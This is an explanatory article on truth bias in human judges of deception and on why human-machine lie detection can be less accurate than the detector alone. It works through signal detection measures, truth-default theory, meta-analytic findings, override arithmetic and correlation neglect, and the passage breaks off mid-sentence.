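# Truth bias in human reviewers, and why human-machine detection systems can do worse than the machine alone

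## What are truth bias and hybrid detection?

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence, or the actual share of honest messages, warrants. In hybrid detection, a person and an automated detector both contribute to the verdict on a message, and the person usually makes the final decision. Truth bias is relevant to hybrid detection whenever the detector raises a warning and the person must decide whether to believe the warning or the message.

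Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, used an account of a car accident in a lie-detection experiment. They told readers that its author might have lied to get more money from an insurer. In the account, a driver leaving a mall stops at a red light. When the light turns green, the driver starts to turn, and a car from the side runs its own red light and hits the driver's car in the rear. The driver gets out to confront the other motorist, who speeds away. Suppose that a detector scores this account near the lying end of its scale. A person then reads it, finds nothing odd because people do run red lights and sometimes drive off afterwards, and gives a final verdict of "honest". This is an override, a final human verdict that reverses the machine's.

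A single override is little evidence of harm, since the reviewer may well have been right. Any harm shows up only over many statements. When Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, let people freely overrule a detector that was right 69% of the time, accuracy fell to chance. They had a sensible reason to combine the two, since people can notice things a detector misses. A traveller might write, for instance, that they will take the tube into London from Stansted Airport, which the tube does not reach. A reader who knows London would notice this, but a detector built on word counts, as theirs was, could not. Many people also object to giving a machine responsibility for verdicts that can ruin someone, in court or elsewhere.

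Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people presume honesty unless something triggers suspicion. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine measures truth bias as the proportion of messages a person judges honest, and reports that it is always above 0.50 in his research. This figure has to be compared with the proportion of messages that are actually honest. Someone who judges 80 out of 100 messages honest is leaning toward belief if only 60 are honest, but is about right on the total if 80 are.

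### Scores, cut-offs and error rates

The invented example below illustrates the other measures. It has 100 statements, of which 40 are lies and 60 are honest. A detector has given each one a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

| Suspicion score | Lies | Honest statements |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 16 | 4 |
| 60–79 | 12 | 8 |
| 40–59 | 6 | 12 |
| 20–39 | 4 | 18 |
| 0–19 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

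The base rate, the share of items that are deceptive, is 40%. A cut-off turns each score into a verdict. With the cut-off at 60, the detector flags everything in the top two rows, 28 lies and 12 honest statements. Its true positive rate, the share of lies that it flags, is 28 out of 40, or 70%. Its true negative rate, the share of honest statements that it clears, is 48 out of 60, or 80%. It classifies 76 of the 100 statements correctly.

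Lowering the cut-off to 40 catches six more lies and raises the true positive rate to 85%. It also flags twelve more honest statements, so the true negative rate drops to 60% and accuracy to 70%. Every choice of cut-off involves this trade-off. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. In its example, a doctor who acts on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting on a 2% probability finds 95 of the cancers but falsely alarms 50 of the healthy women. The test is equally good at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women at both thresholds.

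Both rates change with the cut-off, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't depend on it, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one lie and one honest statement. The lie is in a higher row in 1,760 pairs, and the two share a row in 340. Counting each tie as half a success gives 1,930 out of 2,400, an AUC of 0.80. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, the more accurate of the two simulated detectors had an AUC of 0.90, and the judgements of the people who saw its verdicts had an AUC of 0.76.

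### Discrimination and criterion

If two people read the same 100 statements without the detector and each judges 80 honest and 20 deceptive, they have the same truth bias by Levine's ratio.

One of them, the guesser, cannot tell lies from truths at all, so the 20 accusations fall at random, on average on 8 lies and 12 honest statements. The other, the strict reader, ranks the statements as well as the detector does but requires strong proof before accusing anyone, and flags only the top row of the table, which contains 16 lies and 4 honest statements.

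The difference between them is one of discrimination, meaning how well a judge separates deceptive from honest items wherever the cut-off is set. What they share is a high criterion, the amount of evidence a judge requires before calling something deceptive. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals and psychologists then took over, puts a number on each. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas. Written for lie detection, with TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the share of honest statements wrongly flagged, they are:

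d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") measures discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths, and is 0 for somebody who guesses. The criterion, c, is 0 when the judge leans neither way and rises as the judge demands more proof of lying.

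| | Lies flagged (of 40) | Honest statements flagged (of 60) | Share judged honest | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, cut-off 60 | 28 | 12 | 60% | 76% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Guesser | 8 | 12 | 80% | 56% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Strict reader | 16 | 4 | 80% | 72% | 1.25 | 0.88 |

Both readers are less accurate than the detector and believe too many statements, but only the strict reader would gain from being more suspicious. If the strict reader also flagged the second row of the table, accuracy would rise from 72% to 76%, the same as the detector's. The guesser makes accusations at random, so doubling them would bring the totals to 16 lies and 24 honest statements. The guesser would miss fewer lies but wrongly flag more honest statements, and accuracy would fall from 56% to 52%.

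Real readers can perform much like the guesser. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, readers who worked without a machine correctly identified 24% of the lies and 78% of the honest statements, with an AUC of 0.52. They were right far more often about honest statements than about lies, a pattern Levine calls the veracity effect, but they could barely tell the two apart. A generous criterion alone can produce a high score on honest statements. The same confusion between bias and skill arises in research on misinformation, where Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, likewise measured people's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from their general readiness to accept claims.

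The distinction also matters in a hybrid system because the reviewer can see the detector's verdict. A reviewer who sees an informative score but discriminates no better than the guesser has not used that score. Reviewers can therefore lose accuracy that the machine had by leaning toward "true", by failing to use the machine's information, or both. The share of messages they judge honest isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

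A high criterion can be the right choice. The strict reader's cut-off produces eight fewer false accusations than the detector's but twelve more missed lies. If a false accusation is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed lie, the strict reader's cut-off is better and the detector's is too low. Locke and Robinson state the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common each kind of case is and on the value of each kind of right and wrong answer. A reviewer can therefore demand "too much" proof only relative to a given base rate and given values. Most of the experiments measure accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad, so a reviewer who thinks false accusations are worse will look biased by that measure.

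The base rate also affects accuracy directly. Levine describes a model that he and Hee Sun Park proposed, in which overall accuracy is accuracy on honest messages times their share, plus accuracy on lies times their share. For the guesser, this gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56. If 90% of statements are honest, the same guesser's accuracy rises to 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, with no improvement in skill. Someone who judged every statement honest without reading it would be right 90% of the time in that setting, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

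### Better than the human, or better than both?

A company that announces that its hybrid system beats unaided reviewers is claiming augmentation, which means that the hybrid does better than the human alone. Complementarity is a harder standard because the hybrid must also do better than the machine alone. In the invented example, a guesser who took some of the detector's advice and reached 68% would have gained twelve points over working alone, but the detector alone would still have scored eight points higher.

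In practice, people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The system would look like a success if people's accuracy with the AI were compared only with their accuracy without it. The same research also found a case of complementarity, where people and the AI together do better than either alone. On sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

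Pooled results resemble the hotel example more than the bird one. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g to express differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, hybrids beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two components by 0.23. Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The studies were almost entirely different, but the results were similar, with hybrids beating humans alone by 0.53 and falling short of the better component by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include the AI's performance alone. The other nine in ten can be used to test for augmentation but not complementarity, which may lead readers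 of this literature to think that the combination wins.

The right comparison depends on the alternative to the hybrid. If the law or professional ethics rules out a decision by machine, the realistic choice is between a human with the tool and a human without it, so augmentation is the right thing to measure. If the machine could decide all or most cases alone, a hybrid that is less accurate than the machine needs some justification other than accuracy.

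### Neighbouring biases and two kinds of review

Truth bias is an attitude to the message, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are attitudes to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's verdict even when it is more accurate than one's own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found this tendency to be especially strong in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes. In the car accident case, truth bias and algorithm aversion would both lead the reviewer to clear the driver. But if the detector wrongly clears a liar, only algorithm aversion gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the verdict.

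Human review of machine output comes in two forms. In one, a detector has judged a message from somebody else and the reviewer checks its verdict, as with the insurance claim. In the other, the AI system wrote the message, such as an answer to a question, a summary of a file or a report that a piece of work is finished, and the reviewer decides whether to accept it. The same measures apply to this second form, with "faulty" in place of "deceptive". The base rate becomes the share of answers that contain a fault, and the true positive rate becomes the share of faulty answers that the reviewer catches. The change of word is necessary because much of what an AI system gets wrong involves no attempt to mislead, and Levine (2014) defines honest communication as communication without deceptive purpose, which need not be accurate.

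The change of job also reverses how a trusting reviewer treats the machine's output. Reviewers override the lie detector when they believe the driver, but go along with the chatbot when they believe its answer. In the chatbot case, an observer who sees only the final verdicts could not tell whether truth bias or automation bias caused them.

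## Why do people believe by default, and how strong is the tendency?

Communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks introduced the term "truth bias" in 1986, in work on personal relationships. *Electronic Deception* sums up their idea as a basic assumption that one's partner is telling the truth. Levine took up the subject as a graduate student with McCornack. In an experiment the two published in 1990, even participants they had made highly suspicious leaned toward belief. Levine recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first attributed this tendency to flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor record at catching lies. He later came to see it as useful and mostly leading people to the right conclusion. He had planned to call his account "Truth Bias Theory" but changed "bias" to "default", partly because "bias" sounds like a fault. He published the theory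 as an article in 2014 and as a book, *Duped*, in 2019.

### From belief to suspicion and back

Levine (2014) argues that listeners usually believe a speaker because the possibility of a lie never comes to mind, not because they have weighed up the speaker's honesty. David Clare and Levine tested this in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) by showing people true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either face to face or on video. Some participants wrote down what they had been thinking before they were asked to judge the speaker's honesty, and fewer than 5% of them mentioned honesty or deception. People may have doubts that they don't write down, so 5% could be too low, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners routinely check for lies.

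Levine calls whatever ends this state a trigger. His examples are an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with what the listener already knows, and a warning from a third party. A detector would presumably count as a third party. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious, which for Levine means suspending judgement and looking for evidence.

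Accusing someone takes more evidence than suspecting them. A suspicious listener who finds enough evidence concludes that the speaker lied. One who doesn't may stay suspicious for a while, but eventually goes back to believing. A reviewer who sees a warning about the car accident story, rereads the story and finds nothing wrong could clear the driver in the same way, without having ignored the warning.

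Levine therefore distinguishes the truth-default from truth bias. The truth-default is a state of mind in which people don't consider whether a speaker is honest. Truth bias is the measured proportion of messages that people judge honest. In most experiments, researchers measure it by asking people outright whether a speaker is lying, which is likely to end the default. The default can produce truth bias, but truth bias can also have other causes.

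Levine thinks believing by default serves people well because communication would become hopelessly slow if everyone had to verify everything, and because most of what people say is honest anyway. He argues that societies control lying mainly by forbidding and punishing it, which takes less effort than having every listener check every message. His evidence that people are mostly honest comes from work with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster, in which they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. The most common answer was zero, and a small number of prolific liars told most of the lies. Researchers found the same pattern in Britain, the Netherlands and an American high-school sample. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, likewise conclude from the literature that people are generally honest and that most dishonesty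 is fairly harmless or well meant.

Much of this evidence comes from people's own reports of their lying, and prolific liars may not be candid about it. The average is also a poor guide to how often people lie in any particular setting. Levine holds that people lie when the truth gets in the way of something they want, which might happen in an insurance claim, so trust that works well in conversation could work badly for someone reviewing claims.

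### How large is the bias?

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 short messages from strangers, without training, equipment or a chance to investigate.

Judges were right 54% of the time on average. They correctly classified 61.3% of the honest messages but only 47.6% of the lies, which is the veracity effect described earlier. They judged about 57% of all messages honest, or 55% when Bond and DePaulo gave more weight to the more precise studies. Nearly all the studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, so judges called messages honest only five to seven percentage points more often than they should have. Publication bias doesn't seem to have inflated this figure, since unpublished studies showed slightly more truth bias than published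 ones.

In signal detection theory, the rates of 61.3% and 47.6% correspond to a d′ of about 0.23 and a criterion c of about 0.17, which means the judges were very poor at telling lies from truths and slightly reluctant to accuse. The same formulas give the unaided readers in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment a d′ of 0.07 and a c of 0.74. Those readers were far more reluctant to accuse than the average judge, so the pooled value of c is a poor guide to the strength of the bias in any one task.

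Bond and DePaulo found the same thing across the literature. After they removed chance variation, the share of messages people believed varied almost twice as much between studies as their accuracy did. Judges were neither more nor less accurate overall in studies where they believed more messages. In studies where judges caught more lies, they tended to believe fewer of the honest messages, which Bond and DePaulo attribute mainly to differences in the threshold for calling a message a lie rather than in skill.

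*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), published in *Communication Research*, re-examines the data from Bond and DePaulo (2006) in light of truth-default theory, which did not exist when they published. It focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the even split between lies and truths. That split is important because accuracy depends on the proportion of lies to truths.

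### When does believing everyone pay?

In the Park–Levine model, which the previous section applied to an invented reader, accuracy depends on the share of messages that are lies. If that share is p, Bond and DePaulo's averages give an accuracy of 0.613 × (1 − p) + 0.476 × p. Someone who believes every message has an accuracy of 1 − p, and the truth-default would produce the same result if nothing ever triggered suspicion. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people in the truth-default state correctly believe honest messages and are duped by lies.

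| Share of lies | Accuracy of an average judge | Accuracy of believing everyone | Lies the judge catches, per 1,000 messages | Honest messages the judge wrongly accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.4% | 50% | 238 of 500 | 193 of 500 |
| 5% | 60.7% | 95% | 24 of 50 | 367 of 950 |

Judging messages one by one is slightly more accurate than believing them all when half are lies, but far less accurate when 5% are. In the 5% case, the judge catches 24 lies but makes 367 false accusations, so only 6% of the accusations are correct. When fewer than about 45% of messages are lies, an average judge would be right more often by believing every message.

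A much better judge would face the same problem. Accusations raise accuracy only if they hit more lies than truths, which requires

TPR ÷ FPR > (1 − p) ÷ p

When 5% of statements are lies, the right-hand side is 19. The left-hand side is about 1.2 for the average judge and 3.5 for the invented detector from the previous section, which flags 70% of lies and 20% of honest statements. That detector would be right 79.5% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who believed every statement.

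Believing every statement also means missing every lie, so the policy would not suit a fraud department. If 5% of statements are lies, the average judge's accusations are worth making only if a missed lie is at least 15 times as bad as a false accusation. That may be true of a bomb threat but is unlikely for a small insurance claim.

The calculation assumes that people judge in the same way however common lies are. Levine supports this with several experiments in which accuracy rose as the share of honest messages increased. Bond and DePaulo are more cautious about everyday settings, where listeners have some idea how much lying to expect, and liars who can choose where to lie will do so where people are most trusting.

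### Rival explanations

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. Philosophers call this view Spinozan, in contrast to the Cartesian view that people can consider a claim before taking a side. If Gilbert is right, people who are too distracted to take the later step should believe too much. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, describes two of his experiments that support this prediction. In one, distracted people misremembered false statements as true far more often than true ones as false. In the other, distracted participants read a fictional police report with some details labeled false, and they still recommended longer prison sentences when those details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory. Pantazi and colleagues point to many other studies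 in which people based conclusions on information despite an explicit warning that it was false.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, disputes the general conclusion. He cites work suggesting that Gilbert's results hold mainly for uninformative statements on subjects people know nothing about, and other experiments in which people disbelieved as quickly and easily as they believed. Even if Gilbert is right, his theory concerns the first moments of understanding, and a reviewer has time to reconsider. It may explain why a false claim keeps influencing someone who knows it is false, but it is less helpful in explaining why someone with the time and instructions to look for lies decides there are none.

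Street explains truth bias as a sensible guess. He distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a telling detail, from general knowledge about the situation, such as how often people in it lie. When the particular information is weak, people rely more on general knowledge. Behavioural signs of lying are nearly always weak, and in most people's experience most speakers are honest, so people guess "honest".

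Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, describe this as a Bayesian account. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader notices something that is twice as common in lies as in truths. If the reader expects 5% of speakers to lie, the chance that this one is lying rises only to about 10%, and "honest" is still a much better guess. If the reader expects 60% to lie, the same evidence, given the same weight, raises the chance to 75%, and "lying" is the better guess.

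Some of the best evidence for Street's view comes from experiments he ran with Daniel Richardson. People who had to answer "lie" or "truth" showed the usual bias, but it shrank when they could also answer "unsure", as it should if many "truth" answers are guesses. Street also points to an experiment by Murray and Karen Millar in which people who had been made suspicious gave about as many "lie" verdicts when distracted as when not. If belief were a default that takes effort to overcome, distraction should have led them to give fewer "lie" verdicts.

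Street's account has gaps, some of which he admits. It doesn't specify which pieces of general knowledge people use or how they combine them. Making people suspicious often reduces truth bias without reversing it, which is odd if expectations alone determine which way people guess. He suggests that people may combine the new suspicion with their long-standing belief that others are honest. His main complaint about Levine's theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended, which makes the theory hard to test because anything that leads to an accusation can be counted as a trigger afterwards.

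Levine and Street agree that their theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, but they disagree about how people reach a judgement. Levine thinks that disbelief needs a trigger and belief does not, while Street thinks that people reach both verdicts by the same process. Street therefore predicts that where people expect lies and have little else to go on, accuracy should rise as lies become more common, the reverse of the usual pattern in the Park–Levine model. Testing this prediction would help to settle the disagreement.

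Bond and DePaulo favour a more social explanation. They argue that people excuse their own lies as practical necessities but treat other people's as serious moral failings. Calling a statement a lie therefore means calling the speaker a liar, which people are reluctant to do. People also expect liars to look tormented by guilt, and because most liars don't, people believe most lies.

The pooled results fit this idea reasonably well. People judging someone they were talking to believed 65% of messages, while people watching the speaker talk to someone else believed about 55%. Five studies that compared partners and onlookers directly also found partners more trusting. Judges were also more trusting of speakers they had already seen. But Bond and DePaulo say that their analysis is not a test of the idea, and partners might be more trusting for other reasons, such as being busy with the conversation.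 An unwillingness to think of someone as a liar could also explain why readers believe written statements by strangers they will never meet, but embarrassment in front of the speaker hardly could.

### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

If truth bias depends on what people expect, it should weaken or reverse among people who expect lies. Street cites research that found a bias toward "lie" among police officers and in prison, though Levine has never found one in his own data. But in Bond and DePaulo's larger collection, professionals such as police, judges, customs officials and auditors judged 52% of messages honest, compared with 56% for everyone else. In the studies where professionals and laypeople judged the same messages, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the professionals were no better at telling lies from truths. Some police samples do show a lie bias,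 but experience with liars doesn't reliably produce one.

The speaker's situation also matters. Levine and his colleagues found that people believe nearly all confessions but are more willing to doubt denials, presumably because few people have a reason to confess falsely. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges who saw only silent video believed 47% of these speakers. But Levine reports that people are more likely to believe an answer when they have heard somebody question the speaker, even though questioning improves their accuracy only if it is well aimed.

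The clearest reversal comes from news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled data from 67 experimental articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were better at rating false news as false than true news as true, by about a third of a standard deviation, so their errors leaned toward disbelief. They still rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. Participants judged whether a story was accurate, not whether somebody was lying, and a story can be inaccurate without anyone lying. Still, the result is easier to explain on Street's account, since people may have learned to trust news less than a person talking to them.

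According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, large replication studies found that trusting people show more truth bias but are no better or worse at detecting lies. Forewarning people about deception can also make them less trusting, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

### Is the bias an artefact of the laboratory?

In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 samples of judges, exactly half of the statements judged were lies. Critics can reasonably object that no ordinary conversation is like this, and that believing by default works well elsewhere and looks like an error only because the experiments include so many lies.

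The objection is right about overall accuracy. The same judge scores 54% when half the messages are lies and 61% when 5% are, and someone who believes every message goes from 50% to 95%. But the even split does not create the veracity effect, because accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies are calculated separately, and changing the mix of messages doesn't alter either unless people also change how they judge.

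The split between truths and lies does affect whether the judges count as biased. If they kept their average rates of judging truths and lies honest in a setting with 5% lies, they would judge about 61% of messages honest when 95% were. Measured against the actual share of honest messages, they would be far too suspicious, not gullible.

The experiments also seem to make people warier than usual, since nobody suspects four people in ten on an ordinary day. Bond and DePaulo argue that people outside the laboratory accept much of what they hear without thinking about it, while an experiment forces them to decide, so the 56% or so of messages that judges believe may understate everyday trust. Clare's finding that few people think about deception unprompted supports this. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, adds that people do judge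 honesty in daily life, and proposes that a personal stake in the outcome is one reason they start. The forced choice between "lie" and "truth" probably has the opposite effect, making people look more trusting than they are, since the bias shrinks when they can say that they are unsure.

These experiments are also artificial because participants have no outside evidence. Levine, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered real lies. Most had relied on a confession or on evidence that contradicted the story, often well after the event, and very few had caught the liar by manner alone. When Levine and his colleagues let experts question possible cheaters freely, the experts were right more than 90% of the time. The poor accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's data therefore applies to people who must decide on the spot from the message alone. Many reviewers of automated warnings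 are in much the same position. Somebody has already raised the possibility of a lie, and the reviewer must give a verdict but may have only the statement and the machine's score to consult.

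## How can adding a human make a detector worse?

A reviewer with the final say over a detector's verdicts can change the system's accuracy only by overriding them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives a formula for a related case, in which a method overrules the majority vote among several answers. The change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, divided by the number of cases. An override there can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. When the only verdicts are "lie" and "honest", every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are corrections.

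Suppose a detector judges 1,000 statements and gets 690 right. Reviewers override 200 of its verdicts, correcting 80 errors and creating 120. That leaves 690 + 80 − 120 = 650 correct verdicts, and accuracy falls from 69% to 65%.

These reviewers were better than chance at spotting the detector's mistakes. Of their overrides, 40% were corrections, compared with the 31% expected if they had overridden verdicts at random. They reversed 26% of the wrong verdicts and 17% of the right ones, so they were about one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. But the right verdicts outnumber the wrong ones by 690 to 310, so they would have to be about 2.2 times as likely just to correct as many errors as they introduce. The more accurate the detector, the harder it is for the same reviewer to improve on it. They would have to be nine times as likely with a detector that is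 right 90% of the time, and nineteen times as likely with one that is right 95% of the time.

If all 200 overrides cleared people the detector had flagged, the reviewers prevented 80 false accusations and let 120 lies through. That may still be worthwhile if false accusations are sufficiently worse than missed lies.

### Requiring agreement, or letting either party flag

Suppose the reviewer sees only the statements the detector flags, and a flag stands only if the reviewer agrees. The reviewer can then remove false alarms but cannot catch a lie the detector missed, so the true positive rate can only stay the same or fall. If the detector catches 80% of lies and the reviewer upholds 40% of its correct flags, the system catches 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of lies.

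What happens to accuracy depends on the false flags and the base rate. Suppose the detector also flags 20% of honest statements, and the reviewer upholds 30% of those flags. Out of 1,000 statements:

| Share of lies | Lies caught, detector alone | Lies caught, with reviewer | Honest statements flagged, detector alone | Honest statements flagged, with reviewer | Accuracy, detector alone | Accuracy, with reviewer |
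|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 80% | 63% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 57 of 950 | 80% | 91% |

The reviewer behaves identically in both rows. When half the statements are lies, only 23% of the cancelled flags are false. When 5% are lies, 85% are, so even a reviewer with little skill is usually right to cancel a flag. Clearing everyone would be even more accurate, at 95%. Doctors face the same trade-off when they combine tests, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* finds that requiring several positive results is more attractive when a disease is rare.

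The calculation above uses the share of flags that the reviewer upholds after seeing them. A designer who knows only how the reviewer performs alone must assume that the reviewer and the machine catch lies independently in order to multiply their catch rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes a case where that assumption fails. Antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19 can take weeks to develop, and by then a PCR test may no longer find the virus. The two tests therefore tend to detect different infected people, so requiring both to be positive would miss more infections than the multiplication predicts.

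Unaided readers in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment caught 24% of lies. If a detector that catches 80% of lies could flag one only when such a reader agreed, the pair would catch 19%, assuming their successes were independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 4%, if the readers caught every lie the detector missed, to 24%, if the detector caught every lie the readers did. The lower limit comes from a rule in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, which adds the two catch rates and subtracts 100%.

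Flagging a statement when either party suspects it has the opposite effect. Those readers also flagged 22% of honest statements. If their judgements were independent of the detector's, the pair would catch 85% of lies instead of 80%, but would wrongly flag 38% of honest statements instead of 20%. Among 1,000 statements, half of them lies, the pair would catch 24 more lies but make 88 more false accusations, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%. This rule suits situations where missing a lie is much worse than making a false accusation, or where the second party can detect things the first cannot.

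A designer who expects reviewers to cancel many flags could lower the detector's cut-off to compensate. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms, where an alarm prompts an operator to check for a fault. They found that the best cut-off for the alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and operator together. The best setting for the pair depends on how the operator monitors, which depends on workload. A designer who lowers the cut-off therefore cannot assume that reviewers will still uphold 40% of correct flags when they have many more flags to check.

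### Noise and bias

Override counts measure the loss in accuracy but don't explain it. A simple model can distinguish a reviewer's bias toward answering "true" from a failure to use the machine's information.

Suppose the detector gives each statement a score, and the scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.496 for lies and −0.496 for honest statements. The detector labels a statement a lie when its score is positive. It correctly labels about 69% of the lies and about 69% of the honest statements, because Φ(0.496) = 0.69, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

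A reviewer who cannot tell lies from truths adds a personal impression to the score. The impression is as likely to be wrong as right, and also has a standard deviation of 1. The average totals for lies and honest statements are still the same distance apart, but individual totals are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Accuracy falls to Φ(0.496 ÷ 1.41), about 64%. If the reviewer also leans toward "true" and calls a statement a lie only when the total exceeds 1, accuracy falls to about 61%.

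| | Lies judged correctly | Honest statements judged correctly | Accuracy with equal numbers of each | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |
| With noise | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0.70 | 0 |
| With the lean toward "true" | 31% | 93% | 62% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| With both | 36% | 85% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The lean toward "true" moves the cut-off but doesn't change d′, which measures how well the detector separates lies from truths. Moving the cut-off back would therefore recover all the lost accuracy. Noise lowers d′, and changing the cut-off can't restore it. The two effects also depend differently on the base rate. If only 5% of statements were lies, the lean would raise the detector's accuracy from 69% to 90%, while noise alone would still lower it to 64%.

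A loss can't always be divided between its causes. In the table, noise alone causes a loss of 5 points and the lean alone causes a loss of 7, but together they cause a loss of only 8. Removing the noise first would recover about 1 point, and removing the lean first would recover about 3, so whichever was removed first would seem the smaller problem.

A reviewer can be consistent and still add noise. If a reviewer always distrusts clumsy writing, but clumsy writers lie no more than others, that distrust has the same effect on accuracy as a coin toss. The size of the effect depends on how much weight the reviewer's impression gets. If it gets twice the weight of the detector's score, accuracy falls to 59%, and a reviewer who ignores the score altogether is right half the time.

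Even ideal weighting would achieve very little if the reviewer has almost no skill. Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided readers had a d′ of 0.07. With ideal weighting, such a reader would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to this detector's accuracy, assuming the two draw on separate evidence. Equal weighting would lower the accuracy by more than 4 points.

### What if both rely on the same evidence?

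In practice, the reviewer's impression often overlaps with the detector's evidence, although we have treated the two as unrelated so far. A reviewer may doubt a statement because it contains few details, unaware that the detector gave it a high score for the same reason.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show why it matters whether a human and an AI use separate evidence. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If they use separate evidence, a flag from both means an 83.1% chance. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, a flag from both still means a 6.5% chance. A doctor who takes the second flag as independent confirmation would be 83% sure of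 a diagnosis that is probably wrong. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the new information it contains and a penalty for using it badly. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the value. This division is exact for some ways of scoring predictions, such as squared error, but not for simple accuracy.

The same six researchers deal with yes-or-no decisions in a separate paper. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat evidence as a pool of equally informative cues, of which the person sees some and the AI sees some. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party sums up its cues in a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. A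 person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

(person's log-likelihood ratio) + trust × (AI's log-likelihood ratio)

Trust is 1 when the person takes the AI's evidence at face value and less than 1 when the person discounts it. An ideal reasoner would also correct for the overlap. Kong and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner with the AI's advice is at least as accurate as the person or the AI alone, so in their model any shortfall comes from how the person uses the advice.

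Suppose a worker has nine cues and is right 70% of the time, while a weaker AI has three of the same nine cues and is right 62% of the time. The AI knows nothing that the worker doesn't. A worker who adds its evidence at full trust counts three cues twice and the other six once, and accuracy slips to 69%. Advice lowers the worker's accuracy whenever

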